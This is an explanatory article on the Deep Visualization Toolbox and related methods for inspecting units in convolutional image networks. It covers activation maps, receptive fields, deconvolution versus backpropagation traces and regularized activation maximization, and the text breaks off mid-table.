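# The Deep Visualization Toolbox and other interactive tools for inspecting units in convolutional networks

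## Convolutional networks, their units and the problem of seeing inside them

The Deep Visualization Toolbox is an open-source program for inspecting a neural network that classifies images. It passes a picture from a webcam or a file through the network and displays the values that each layer computes. When the user selects one element of the network, the program also shows stored images that help to explain what that element responds to. Five researchers released it in 2015: Jason Yosinski and Hod Lipson of Cornell University, Jeff Clune and Anh Nguyen of the University of Wyoming, and Thomas Fuchs of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. The code repository was created on 25 April 2015, according to *DeepVis Toolbox*, an entry in Ecosyste.ms' catalogue of open-source software. The accompanying paper, *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* by Yosinski, Clune and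 colleagues (2015), dates from 22 June. The group presented it at the Deep Learning Workshop of that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Lille, held on 10 and 11 July according to *Deep Learning Workshop at ICML 2015* by Cho, one of the workshop's organizers.

By then such networks were approaching human accuracy on several recognition tasks, but the people who built them could say little about how they worked. The networks were usually called "black boxes", which is slightly misleading, because anyone who has the file of a trained network can read every number in it and repeat every multiplication. The network in the toolbox is hard to understand because it contains about 60 million of these numbers, which interact through non-linear steps and have no labels.

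### From pixels to class scores

The toolbox comes with its own network, a near copy of AlexNet that runs on the neural network software Caffe. AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet challenge, a yearly contest in recognizing what a photograph shows, and researchers still used it widely in 2015. BAIR, the Berkeley laboratory behind Caffe, describes its own reference network as AlexNet "with a minor variation". Yosinski's group followed Caffe in putting normalization (a rescaling of activations) after pooling instead of before it.

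Convolutional networks are built from artificial neurons. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes a neuron as multiplying each of its inputs by a weight, adding the products to get a total x, and outputting f(x), where f is a fixed function. In a convolutional network, many neurons share the same weights.

A photograph enters the network as a grid of 227×227 pixels with three colour values each, minus the average of the training images. The first layer, conv1, has 96 filters, each a small block of 363 weights (11×11 pixels by three colours). The network lays a filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it and adds up the products. Then it shifts the filter by four pixels and repeats this. There are (227 − 11)/4 + 1 = 55 positions in each direction, so every filter produces a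 55×55 grid of results, which is one channel of the layer. Because the weights stay the same at every position, a filter that matches a vertical edge gives a high result wherever the picture has such an edge.

Each result then goes through a rectifier, the function f(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without a non-linear step like this, a stack of layers would amount to a single weighted sum. Krizhevsky's group preferred the rectifier to the older tanh function because networks with rectifiers train much faster.

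Max pooling follows conv1, conv2 and conv5. The network moves a small window over each channel and keeps only the largest value at each position of the window. This shrinks the grids (from 55×55 to 27×27 after conv1) and makes the exact position of a feature matter less. Later convolutional layers take the channels from the layer below as input, just as conv1 takes the colour channels of the image. A conv3 filter, for example, covers a 3×3 patch of all 256 channels from the layer below, so it can respond to combinations of simpler patterns.

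The last three layers give up the spatial arrangement. After the final pooling 9,216 numbers remain (256 channels of 6×6), and each of the 4,096 neurons in fc6 has a separate weight for every one of them, which is why engineers call the layer fully connected. The next layer, fc7, has another 4,096 neurons, and fc8 has 1,000, one for each class. A final step, the softmax, turns the 1,000 scores z into probabilities that add up to one:

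p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

A class that scores one point higher than another is about 2.7 times as probable. Caffe's *filter visualization* notebook follows a photograph of a cat through all these steps in the reference network. The five most probable classes are, in order, tabby, tiger cat, Egyptian cat, red fox and lynx.

The notebook also lists the shape of every layer. The weight counts below come from multiplying the dimensions in each shape and leave out the additive constants.

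| Layer | Inputs to each neuron | Output | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 11×11×3 | 96×55×55 | 34,848 |
| conv2 | 5×5×48 | 256×27×27 | 307,200 |
| conv3 | 3×3×256 | 384×13×13 | 884,736 |
| conv4 | 3×3×192 | 384×13×13 | 663,552 |
| conv5 | 3×3×192 | 256×13×13 | 442,368 |
| fc6 | 9,216 | 4,096 | 37,748,736 |
| fc7 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 16,777,216 |
| fc8 | 4,096 | 1,000 | 4,096,000 |

(Filters on conv2, conv4 and conv5 cover only half of the channels below. This is a leftover from AlexNet, which its makers had to split over two graphics cards.)

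The network has about 61 million parameters. The five convolutional layers hold less than 4% of the weights but produce almost 99% of the activations for an image. So a program that displays activations, as the toolbox does, mostly shows values computed with a small fraction of the parameters.

### What the network learned from

The weights start as random numbers and are adjusted by training, not by hand. The network processes a labelled photograph, and a program compares the output with the correct label. Backpropagation then calculates, layer by layer from the output back, how a small change in each weight would change the error. The program moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Training the original AlexNet took about a week on two graphics cards.

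Yosinski and colleagues trained their copy on the 2012 ImageNet data, about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. A network of this kind, Caffe's ImageNet network, ranked the correct class first for 57.4% of images, according to Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*.

The choice of classes matters for what people later claimed to find inside the network. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) describes how the organizers drew the first year's classes at random from the larger ImageNet collection, removed obscure ones by hand, and changed some of the list in later years. The resulting list is an odd sample of the visual world. A textbook, *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), counts 118 dog breeds among the 1,000 classes, while most common household objects are missing. The list also has no class for "face" or "text".

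Faces are nevertheless common in the photographs. *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (2021) found 562,626 faces in 243,198 images, which make up 17% of the 1,000-class set. In 106 classes, more than half of the images contain a face. The network therefore had many examples from which it could learn to detect faces, although no label marked them.

### Units, activation maps and two kinds of representation

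The number of neurons in such a network depends on how one counts them. Krizhevsky and his co-authors give 650,000 for AlexNet because they count every position of every channel separately, which gives 43,264 for conv5 alone. Zhou and colleagues list 256 units for the same layer, one per channel, since all 169 positions of a channel share one filter and so detect the same feature in different places. Counting by channel is the useful method for inspection, so a unit here means one channel of a convolutional layer or one neuron of a fully connected layer. The toolbox's network has 10,568 units, including 1,376 channels.

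A unit's activation is the number it outputs for a given image. A channel has one activation per position, and the grid of these activations is its activation map. Unit 151 on conv5, which Yosinski's group labels conv5_151, responds to faces, and its map is a 13×13 grid. If a face is in the upper left of the picture, the high values are in the upper left of the grid and most of the rest is near zero. If the person walks to the right, the high values also move to the right.

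Each cell of the map depends on only part of the image, its receptive field, which grows with depth. For the AlexNet design, Zhou and colleagues give a theoretical width of 19 pixels after the first pooling, 131 on conv4 and 195 after the last pooling, which is nearly the whole image. To measure how much of that area affects a unit in practice, they took the images that activated the unit most strongly, covered them with a small random patch at about 5,000 positions in turn, and recorded how much the activation changed each time. In the ImageNet network, the effective width was roughly 18, 60 and 70 pixels at those three depths, so a unit after the last pooling depends mainly on a region about a third as wide as its theoretical receptive field.

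Whether it makes sense to study units one at a time depends on how the network stores what it has learned. In a local representation, each unit stands for one concept. If unit A is active only for cats, unit B only for dogs and unit C only for cars, then reading A is enough to know whether there is a cat. In a distributed representation, each concept is a pattern over several units. Cats might activate A and B, dogs A and C, and cars B and C. The three units together still distinguish the three concepts, but no single unit does, and someone who inspected A alone would find that it responds to both cats and dogs.

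A unit can also be part of both a local and a distributed code, depending on the concept. Zhou and colleagues note that in networks that recognize scenes, a unit for beds represents beds locally, but it is also part of the distributed pattern of bed, lamp, side table and walls that represents a bedroom. They add that two earlier papers had suggested that networks trained on ImageNet represent objects with a distributed code. If the code were entirely distributed, a program that shows one channel at a time would be of little use.

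### Looking at real images or making new ones

Studying a layer as a whole avoids the issue, for example by reconstructing an image from all of its activations at once. Yosinski and colleagues grant that this is informative, because what a neuron contributes depends on the other neurons in its layer. But they were interested in individual units, which researchers were already studying before computer vision existed. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey, describes how, in the 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed a cat various images while recording from cells in its primary visual cortex. One cell fired strongly at edges of a particular orientation. The survey calls this cell an edge detector and uses "preferred stimuli" for the images that excite it. Researchers now use both terms for artificial units too.

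Yosinski and colleagues divide earlier work on single units into two groups. Dataset-centric methods require a trained network and a collection of images. The simplest method runs every image through the network and displays those that activate the chosen unit most. These are real photographs, the kind of input the network is meant to process. But a photograph of a person contains a face, a collar and a background, and the ranking alone doesn't show which of these activated the unit. Deconvolution, a method from Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus, helps identify the relevant part by tracing the activation back to the pixels.

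It does not help with the other weakness, which the 2019 survey describes. The space of possible images is vast, so the dataset may lack many images that would be informative about a unit. For example, a unit might respond to any round object with two dark spots. If the only such objects in the dataset are faces, all of the unit's top images will be faces, and any reasonable viewer will call it a face detector.

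Network-centric methods need only the network, not a set of images. In 2009 Dumitru Erhan and colleagues started from an arbitrary picture and changed its pixels step by step to raise one unit's activation, a procedure known as activation maximization. Because no dataset limits the result, the pictures tend to fill up with what Yosinski's group calls "hacks": extreme pixel values, fine repetitive patterns, and copies of a motif without any overall structure. Researchers had also found that imperceptible changes to a photograph could make a network misclassify it, and Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune had produced unrecognizable images to which a network assigned a class with high confidence. A synthetic picture may therefore activate a unit very strongly without showing much about how the unit behaves on photographs. Yosinski's group thought that better constraints on the picture could save the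 method, and they try to develop them in the second half of their paper.

The two approaches have nearly opposite weaknesses, since one is limited to the dataset and the other produces images too far from natural ones. A live camera avoids some of these problems because the scenes are real and the user decides what they contain. Someone who suspects that the supposed face unit merely responds to round things with two dark spots can test this by holding up a coat button. Yosinski and colleagues emphasize that users can move, cover or combine objects and watch the activations change, whereas a still image suits slow, detailed study.

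The developers of the Deep Visualization Toolbox had two audiences in mind. Ready-made packages such as Caffe had brought many newcomers to the field, who could apply a network to a new problem without any intuition for why it worked or failed. The developers thought experts would also benefit when trying out new designs or searching for good training settings, and they cited earlier work by Zeiler and Fergus, whose visualizations had led them to use smaller filters in the convolutional layers. The altered network reached the best performance on ImageNet in 2013. That is decent evidence that looking inside a network can help, although it came from still images and from specialists. The developers based their claim that live viewing gives people better intuitions on their own experience with the program and did not test it on other users.

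## The live window: activation maps and backward traces

The left side of the toolbox's window holds the camera picture, an enlarged map of one selected channel and, at the bottom, an image that traces this channel back to the pixels. A grid next to them shows every channel of the current layer. The panels on the right show images that the developers computed in advance and stored as files, while the program recalculates everything else for each frame. In Yosinski and colleagues' published screenshot, the current layer is conv5 and the selected channel, conv5_151, responds to faces.

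### From a camera frame to a grid of tiles

The program shrinks a frame from the webcam to 227×227 pixels, the size the network accepts. This loses a lot of detail. If the camera delivers 720 rows of pixels, a letter 10 pixels tall shrinks to about 3 pixels, so anyone testing a unit for text has to hold the page close to the lens.

The colour values need conversion too. Caffe's example notebook scales them to a range of 0 to 255, changes their order from red-green-blue to blue-green-red, and loads the average ImageNet image to subtract from the input, which centres the values on zero. At a position where the average is 120, a camera value of 200 becomes 80 and a value of 30 becomes −90. Mistakes here are easy to miss because they don't produce an error message. A user who loads another model and leaves the colours in the wrong order still gets maps and probabilities, but for a picture with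 red and blue swapped.

Caffe then runs the forward pass on the computer's main processor or a graphics card. A 2014 laptop could run Caffe's reference network almost 20 times a second, fast enough for the display to follow a moving hand. For people who can't get the program to work on their own machine, the README (reproduced by Ecosyste.ms) suggests a rented Amazon server as a last resort. On the server, the display is much slower and the program can load images only from files, so most of the benefit of a live tool is lost.

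The program draws each channel's activation map as a small grey image and arranges the maps in a grid, row by row in channel order. Conv5 has 256 channels with 13×13 maps, which form a 16×16 grid only 208 pixels wide, not counting the gaps between tiles. Conv1 has the most activations of any layer, 290,400, but its 96 maps of 55×55 still fit into 550×550 pixels as a 10×10 grid with four empty places. A whole layer therefore always fits on an ordinary screen with at least one pixel per activation, so the user doesn't have to decide in advance which channels might be interesting.

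The cells within a tile follow the layout of the camera picture, but the order of the tiles, one per channel, is arbitrary. If the numbering starts at 0, as it normally does in Python, conv5_151 is in the tenth row and the eighth column, and its neighbours there are no more likely to respond to faces than any other channel. In the fully connected layers, there is no layout even within a tile, since each unit has a single activation. The 4,096 values of fc6 would fill a 64×64 square, but any stripes or clusters a user noticed in it would be accidents of numbering.

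Yosinski's group considers this plain display informative because the network has a single path from input to output. Everything that affects the classification has to pass through every layer, and the user can look at each one, including the pooling and normalization layers. This argument depends on the network's design. The toolbox can also run GoogLeNet, whose path repeatedly splits into parallel branches, so a user who looks at one branch sees only part of what the later layers receive.

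### What the brightness of a cell means

A brighter cell means a higher activation, but which cells a user can compare depends on the exact rule for converting activation to brightness. The developers do not give this rule in the paper or the README, and the two obvious candidates can make the same activations look very different.

Suppose on some frame the activations of channel A range from 0 to 100 and those of channel B from 0 to 5. If the program uses one scale for the whole layer, viewers can compare brightness across tiles, but B's strongest cell has only 5% of full brightness and its tile looks empty. If the program scales each tile separately, the layout of activations is visible in every tile, but viewers can compare brightness only within a tile, because the strongest cells of A and B are both white and the two channels look equally active.

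Both rules are in use elsewhere. The display function in Caffe's notebook scales a whole array of maps by one minimum and one maximum. The browser notebook *visualizing activations of mobilenet with tensorflow js* (2018) has a checkbox that makes it scale each channel by that channel's own minimum and maximum. To tell which rule an unfamiliar program uses, it helps to look for tiles that are dim but not black. If every tile with any activity has at least one white cell instead, each tile has its own scale.

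The choice can matter a great deal on conv1. Yosinski and colleagues measured the average activations of the layer's edge filters over the ImageNet validation images, using four separately trained networks. The five lowest-frequency filters, which respond to coarse patterns of light and dark, had an average activation of 90. The five highest-frequency filters, which respond to fine stripes, averaged 5.4, about 17 times less. On a common scale that shows 90 as white, 5.4 would be grey level 15 out of 255, which most viewers would take for black.

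The fine filters don't necessarily matter less. The group hypothesizes that the weights leading from them to conv2 are larger, which would let both fine and coarse patterns affect the next layer. In the higher layers, most channels have similar averages, and a few have unusually small or large ones. It is therefore safer to compare tiles on conv5 than on conv1, unless one of the exceptional channels sets the scale for all the others.

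In video, if the program recalculates a common scale for each frame, a cell can become darker while its activation stays the same. For example, an activation of 30 appears at half brightness when the layer's maximum is 60, but at a quarter when another channel reaches 120. A viewer could easily mistake the dimming for one unit suppressing another.

Reading the exact numbers would avoid the problem of scaling, but they have no natural meaning either. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, an article about a later network, calls activations "unitless numbers" that people can't readily interpret. Suppose we double all the weights of a conv5 filter, along with its additive constant, and halve the weights that fc6 applies to that channel. Because the rectifier satisfies max(0, 2x) = 2·max(0, x), the channel's activations would double on every image, but the network's output would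 stay the same. An activation of 40 is therefore high or low only relative to the same channel's activations on other images, and the live window shows one image at a time.

### Which pixels a cell depends on

To locate a pattern more exactly in the picture, one has to work out which pixels can affect each cell. This requires only the windows' sizes and step lengths.

Let r be the width in pixels of the region that affects one cell of a layer, and s the distance in pixels between neighbouring cells. The next layer uses a window of k cells, which moves t cells at a time. The outermost cells of the window are (k − 1)·s pixels apart, and each depends on r pixels of its own, so the new width and spacing are

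r′ = r + (k − 1)·s

s′ = t·s

The pixels have r = 1 and s = 1. In AlexNet-type networks, the pooling windows are three cells wide and move two cells at a time, and the filters after conv1 move one cell at a time.

| Step | Window (k) | Stride (t) | Width (r) | Spacing (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 11 | 4 | 11 | 4 |
| first pooling | 3 | 2 | 19 | 8 |
| conv2 | 5 | 1 | 51 | 8 |
| second pooling | 3 | 2 | 67 | 16 |
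| conv3 | 3 | 1 | 99 | 16 |
| conv4 | 3 | 1 | 131 | 16 |
| conv5 | 3 | 1 | 163 | 16 |

Rectifiers and normalization aren't in the table because they work at one position at a time and don't change the receptive field. The values for the first pooling layer and conv4 agree with the theoretical widths that Zhou's group gives.

Neighbouring conv5 cells are therefore 16 pixels apart, but each has a receptive field 163 pixels wide. If we count pixels and cells from 0, the receptive field of cell i is centred on pixel 17 + 16i. Cell 6, the middle of the 13, is centred on pixel 113, the middle of the picture. A face that moves 48 pixels to the right should shift the bright region by three cells. If it moves 5 pixels, the activations will change somewhat, but the brightest cell will often stay the same.

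A bright cell locates a pattern only roughly, because the receptive fields overlap. Two neighbouring fields share 147 of their 163 columns, or 90%. The pixel in the middle of the picture lies in the receptive fields of an 11-by-11 block of cells, so it can affect 121 of the 169 cells in a tile. In theory, whatever activated a cell could be up to 81 pixels from the centre of the cell's receptive field, more than a third of the width of the picture. Pooling makes the location even less precise. In practice the uncertainty is smaller, because measurements by Zhou and colleagues indicate that the pixels near the centre of a receptive field have most of the influence.

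Cells near the border need extra caution because their receptive fields extend outside the picture, where the network has only the zeros that pad its maps. The receptive field of cell 0 would begin 64 pixels outside. Only the 25 central cells, numbers 4 to 8 in both directions, have receptive fields completely inside the picture. If the activation drops when a face moves towards the edge, the cause may be that part of the face has left the frame or that zeros now fill part of the region the channel depends on, and the tile alone can't show which.

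Stretching the tile over the picture to compare them introduces another error. Each of the 13 cells then spans about 17.5 pixels, and the centre of the first cell is at pixel 8 instead of pixel 17. The stretched and true positions agree in the middle and are about 9 pixels apart at the edges. This error is small next to a receptive field of 163 pixels, but it is a reason not to treat the borders of a bright cell as the outline of an object.

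### Moving, covering and combining objects

The selected-channel pane enlarges one tile so that the user can follow individual cells while the scene changes. Yosinski's group used it to study conv5_151. They changed the scene in front of the camera and loaded photographs from files, including one of lions, and found that the channel stayed active for faces that varied in size, pose, lighting and surroundings.

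Moving an object is the simplest test of what activates a channel. If a bright region follows the object across the tile, the object is probably the cause, since the background hasn't moved. When a second person enters the picture, a channel that responds to faces should show a second bright region, because the same filter runs at every position. The regions will merge if the faces are too close together. This second test doesn't work on fc6, where each unit has just one activation and the user can't see how many faces contributed to it.

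Covering part of an object can lower a filter's activation for more than one reason. If someone puts a hand over their mouth and the activation falls, the mouth may have been important, or the hand itself may have lowered the activation, since it is a new object in the picture and some of the filter's weights are negative. A user can test this by also covering the mouth with a sheet of paper, and then holding the hand beside the face without covering anything. If the activation falls for both covers but not for the hand alone, the missing mouth is the better explanation.

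The display can change even when nothing in the scene does. Yosinski and colleagues were surprised to find that webcam noise alone often changed the probabilities in the output layer. They noticed a similar sensitivity in fc6 and fc7, while conv5 was much steadier. So if an fc7 unit flickers just after the user picks up a cup, the cup may not be the cause. Watching a still scene for a few seconds first gives the user a rough idea of the normal variation.

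These experiments are quick and the user can repeat them at once, which is an advantage over a printed figure. Their weakness is the choice of scenes. An hour at the webcam may produce thousands of frames, but nearly all of them will show the same person in the same room. People also tend to try the things they already suspect. In the developers' screenshot, channel conv5_2 responds most strongly to dog faces but also to flowers, at the bottom of the picture and halfway up the right side. The flowers were there because the cat in front of the camera was on a flowered blanket. Someone who believed that the channel was for dogs would have had little reason to hold up a flower.

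Displaying activation maps is still a common exercise. The textbook *Deep Learning with Python* includes it among three of the most accessible and useful methods for inspecting a convolutional network, and has readers try it on a small network they have trained to tell dogs from cats.

### Tracing a unit back to the pixels

An activation map shows where a channel is active, but not what in the picture activated it. The receptive field of a single conv5 cell contains 163×163 pixels with three colour values each, almost 80,000 numbers. The backward pane shows which of these numbers matter most to a unit. The user chooses the unit and one of two methods, backpropagation or deconvolution (deconv), which define importance differently, and the program passes a signal from the unit down through the layers to the input.

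Backpropagation works as it does in training, except that it starts from the chosen unit instead of the error and the weights stay fixed. It gives a derivative for every colour value of every pixel, which is the rate at which the unit's activation changes with that value. If the derivative for a pixel's red value is 0.02, raising that value by 10 levels should raise the activation by about 0.2. This estimate holds only for small changes, because larger ones may switch rectifiers on or off.

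The program can also stop a backward trace at an intermediate layer instead of continuing to the pixels. According to the README, it can compute the derivative of any unit with respect to any other. A user could start from the score for "Egyptian cat" on fc8 and look at the signal on conv5, where positive values mark activations that would raise the score if they were higher. A bright tile in the forward display shows only that a channel is active, while the derivative estimates how that activity affects a particular output.

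Each type of layer passes the signal back differently. In a convolutional layer, the signal goes back along the same connections that the forward pass used. Suppose a neuron on conv3 feeds two neurons on conv4 with weights of 0.5 and −1, and the signals at those two are 4 and 1. The conv3 neuron then receives 0.5·4 + (−1)·1 = 1. Deconv also treats convolutional layers this way. Its name is somewhat misleading, because it applies the forward filters in the reverse direction and doesn't undo the convolution or recover its input.

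The two methods differ at the rectifiers. Let x be the input that a rectifier received in the forward pass, and g the signal that reaches it from above in the backward pass. The signal that continues downward is

- in backpropagation: g if x > 0, otherwise 0
- in deconv: g if g > 0, otherwise 0

The backpropagation rule follows from calculus. The function max(0, x) has a slope of 1 where x is positive and 0 where x is negative, and lecture slides from the University of Toronto also assign 0 at x = 0. The deconv rule, which doesn't follow from any derivative, applies the rectifier a second time, to the backward signal.

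Yosinski described this recipe before the toolbox existed. In late November 2014, Kim asked the Caffe users' mailing list how to implement Zeiler and Fergus's method (*Asking advice for deconvnet*, Kim 2014). Yosinski replied on 4 December that he didn't believe Caffe had a function for it, but that it basically required only ordinary backpropagation with the rectifier step replaced. He said convolutional and pooling layers could keep their usual backward pass. This was evidently harder than it sounded, because Kim was still working on it in February 2015. The toolbox relies on a slightly modified version of Caffe that includes deconv.

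An example with three neurons shows the difference. The table also includes guided backpropagation, a method from the same period that lets a signal through only if both x and g are positive. The Toronto slides compare it with ordinary backpropagation.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward input x | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Signal from above g | −1 | 4 | 2 |
| Backpropagation | −1 | 0 | 2 |
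| Deconv | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Neuron 1 was active on this picture, and the negative signal means that the chosen unit's activation would be higher if neuron 1 were less active. Backpropagation keeps this signal, so its trace can include parts of the picture that lower the unit's activation. Deconv discards the signal. Neuron 2 was off, and a slightly different input would not have turned it on, so backpropagation stops there. Deconv passes on the full signal of 4, although neuron 2 contributed nothing to the chosen unit's activation. All the methods agree only for neuron 3.

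Deconv drops negative signals at every rectifier, which keeps positive and negative contributions from cancelling each other further down. As a result, the values in the image it produces can't be read as rates of change. The derivatives from backpropagation measure exactly how sensitive the activation is to a change in each pixel, but most viewers want to know how much each pixel contributed. If an activation were the sum of two pixels with values of 100 and 0, the derivative would be 1 for both, even though the activation came entirely from the first pixel.

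The program displays these values, which may be positive or negative, as an image in which grey stands for zero. According to the README, a completely grey pane probably means that the signal is zero everywhere, usually because Caffe skips the derivatives for the input by default. Training doesn't need them, so the user has to turn them on by adding a line to the network's description file. A beginner who didn't know this might conclude that the picture has no effect on the unit.

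### Pooling switches and what a trace depends on

Max pooling also complicates the backward pass, because it discards information. If a window contains the values 1, 5 and 2, the next layer receives only the 5, without its position. The forward pass therefore has to record the position of the largest value in each window. These records are called switches. In the backward pass, the whole signal goes to the recorded position and the others get zero, so a signal of 4 becomes (0, 4, 0).

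Because the pooling windows in this network overlap, one value can be the largest in two or more of them. In the row 1, 5, 9, 7, 3, for example, the 9 is the maximum of both a window over the first three values and a window over the last three. If the signals for these windows are 4 and −1, the position of the 9 receives their sum, 3, and the other positions receive nothing.

The switches explain much of how a deconv image looks, and without them the trace would have almost no sharp outlines. Two pooling layers lie between conv5 and the pixels, with 69,984 and 43,264 windows, and each window has a switch with up to nine possible settings. The picture on the screen determines every setting. If the strongest conv1 activation in a window was at the edge of a cheek, the backward signal returns there and the edge reappears in the trace. Deconv ignores which neurons were active in the forward pass,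 so the picture can shape the result only through the switches, the starting activations and the normalization layers.

A trace therefore depends on both the unit and the picture. When the person in front of the camera turns their head, the trace changes even if the channel's activation is as high as before. A trace helps show which part of a scene activated the channel. It does not show what the channel generally responds to, though a clear image of a face in the lower left corner of the window can easily give that impression.

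Mahendran and Vedaldi argue that it is hard to say precisely what deconv images mean, because some choices in the method are heuristic. To study this, they define a more general construction in which every layer has a reverse layer that may use auxiliary information from the forward pass, such as the pooling switches. The finished image mixes the chosen unit's signal with details of the input stored during the forward pass, and this construction separates the two. Nie, Zhang and Patel strengthened the concern in 2018, when they reported that deconv largely recovers parts of the input image, in a way that depends little on what the network has learned.

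Backward methods are defined separately for each layer type, so they are easy to transfer and vary. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in CNNs* (2016) presents a collection of such methods for another software package, MatConvNet. The collection works with any network built from MatConvNet's layers, and users can add their own layer types. But easy access to a method doesn't make its images easier to interpret. In August 2015, a member of the Caffe mailing list asked in the thread Kim had started whether such visualizations had helped anybody with anything besides writing reports. The next message came more than a year later and was about getting the code to work, not about this question.

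Toolbox users can check how far a deconv trace depends on the selected channel. They can load a photograph from a file, which keeps the scene and camera noise fixed, and step through several channels that are active in the same part of the picture. Outlines that stay in place for every channel can't be evidence about any particular channel. Users can also compare a channel's deconv trace with its backpropagation trace, which is useful because backpropagation blocks the signal at every neuron that was off for this photograph.

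## The stored panels: top images and optimized images

A backward trace shows which part of the current picture activated a unit. Three panels on the right side of the window provide evidence of what the selected unit responds to in general. Each panel contains nine pictures. One shows the unit's top images, the patches of training photographs that activated it most strongly, and another shows a deconv trace of each patch. The third shows optimized images, synthetic pictures that a program made to activate the unit. The panels change only when the user selects another unit, not when the camera picture changes.

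### Forty hours for the top nine

To find the top images, a program runs every training photograph through the network and keeps a running list of each unit's nine highest activations. According to the README in Ecosyste.ms' catalogue, processing 1.3 million photographs for all units took 40 hours on the developers' system, or about nine photographs a second. The developers call such computations "far too expensive to run live", so they ran them beforehand and saved the results as JPEG files. At about 100 kilobytes per unit, the files take up 1.1 GB, almost five times as much as the trained network.

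The developers supply the stored images only for their own network. Someone who loads GoogLeNet or a private model gets activation maps and backward traces immediately, but has to run a long computation before using the stored panels.

The top-image panel shows only the part of each photograph inside the receptive field of the position where the channel's activation was highest. *Understanding How ConvNets See* (Guerzhoy, 2016), a set of slides for an introductory course, describes the same procedure of finding the nine best images for a feature and cropping out the relevant patch. On conv1 the receptive field is only 11 pixels wide, so it is fairly clear what the filter responded to. On conv5 it is 163 pixels wide, so the patch can include a face, a collar and some of the background, which makes the response harder to identify.

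The deconv panel is meant to narrow this down, using the same backward rule as the live pane. Having nine traces helps a little, since an outline that appears in only one probably comes from that photograph. But deconv tends to reproduce parts of its input whichever unit it starts from. If all nine photographs show faces, eyes may therefore appear in every trace even if the unit doesn't respond to eyes.

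### Climbing towards a higher activation

The optimized images need no photographs. Let x be a picture of 227×227 pixels with three colour values each, 154,587 numbers in all, and let a_i(x) be the activation of unit i when the network processes it. Yosinski and colleagues look for the picture

x* = argmax_x (a_i(x) − R_θ(x))

where R_θ is a penalty for unnatural pictures and θ stands for its settings. The values in x are differences from the average ImageNet image, so a picture of zeros is that average and not a black square.

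No formula gives x* directly, so the program starts from a random picture and improves it step by step. Backpropagation supplies the derivative of the activation with respect to each of the 154,587 values. The program moves every value in the direction that raises the activation, then applies an operation r_θ that makes the picture slightly more regular:

x ← r_θ(x + η ∂a_i/∂x)

Here η is the step size. If a pixel's red value is 10, its derivative is 0.02 and η is 50, the gradient step raises the value to 11. r_θ may then shrink the new value, blend it with its neighbours or set it to zero.

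The group uses the operation r_θ instead of the penalty R_θ because it is more general. Any smooth penalty can be turned into an operation by taking a small step down its gradient, but some useful operations don't correspond to the gradient of any penalty. The program can alternate between applying r_θ and taking a gradient step to increase the unit's activation.

The panel can show nine optimized images because different starting pictures lead to different results. The variation among them gives some idea of which changes have little effect on the unit's activation. If a wheel appears at several angles, for example, the activation probably depends little on the angle.

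### Four restraints on the picture

Yosinski's group tested four versions of r_θ, each against a particular defect of unrestrained pictures.

L2 decay multiplies every pixel value by 1 − θ_decay at each step, which stops a few extreme pixels from dominating. Its effect depends heavily on θ_decay. After five steps, a pixel with zero gradient keeps 0.7⁵, or about 17%, of its value if θ_decay is 0.3, but 99.95% if it is 0.0001. Decay also limits how large a pixel value can grow. If every step adds the same amount g, the value v stops growing when v = (1 − θ_decay)(v + g), so its limit is g(1 − θ_decay)/θ_decay. With θ_decay = 0.3, the limit is 2.3 times g, and the picture comes almost entirely from the last few steps. With θ_decay = 0.0001, the limit is 9,999 times g, and a pixel would need tens of thousands of steps to get close.

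Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, which removes fine patterns. If the width setting is the standard deviation in pixels, a single blur of width 1.0 leaves about 1% of the contrast of stripes that alternate from one pixel to the next, but 95% of the contrast of stripes that repeat every 20 pixels. Blurring takes more computation than the other operations, so the group added a second setting for how often to do it. Blurring less often makes little difference if each blur is wider, because n blurs of width w have the same effect as one blur of width w√n. For example, a blur of width 1.0 every four steps smooths about as much as a blur of width 0.5 at every step, as long as the image changes only slightly in between.

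Decay and blur leave a picture with moderate, smooth values, but hardly any of them are zero. Nearly every pixel can raise the activation slightly, so the background fills with faint patterns that contribute almost nothing. The third operation removes the faintest pixels by computing each pixel's norm, √(red² + green² + blue²), and setting all pixels below a chosen percentile to zero. At the 50th percentile, half of the 51,529 pixels are set to zero at each step, and they become nonzero again only if the gradient changes them enough.

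A strong pixel can still be irrelevant to the unit, so the fourth operation removes pixels by their contribution instead. The exact contribution of pixel j is |a_i(x) − a_i(x₋ⱼ)|, where x₋ⱼ is the same picture with pixel j set to zero. This would require a separate forward pass for every pixel. At 20 passes a second, the speed of Caffe's reference network on a 2014 laptop, one optimization step would take 43 minutes. The group therefore treats the activation as linear around the current picture and multiplies each colour value by its derivative:

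contribution of pixel j ≈ |Σ_c x_jc · ∂a_i/∂x_jc|

with c running over the three colours. A pixel with the values 50, −20 and 10 and the derivatives 0.02, 0.01 and −0.03 contributes |1 − 0.2 − 0.3| = 0.5. Another pixel with the values 60, 60 and 60 has a larger norm, but if its derivatives are 0.001, −0.002 and 0.001, its contribution is zero and the operation deletes it. The program has already computed the derivatives for the gradient step, so this estimate costs almost nothing.

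Using the absolute value limits the operation to pixels that make no difference either way, so it leaves pixels that lower the activation alone. Setting those pixels to zero would raise the activation, but the gradient step already moves them in the right direction, and changing a large value to zero in one step would go beyond the range where the linear estimate is reliable.

### Choosing settings by eye

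Too much of any restraint is harmful. Strong decay can make the optimization fail, and strong clipping makes the pictures harder to interpret. To find settings that work together, Yosinski and colleagues generated pictures with 300 random combinations of settings, looked through them and chose four combinations that complement each other.

| Setting | Decay | Blur width | Blur every | Norm percentile | Contribution percentile |
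|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 4 steps | 50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0 | off | 20 | 0 |
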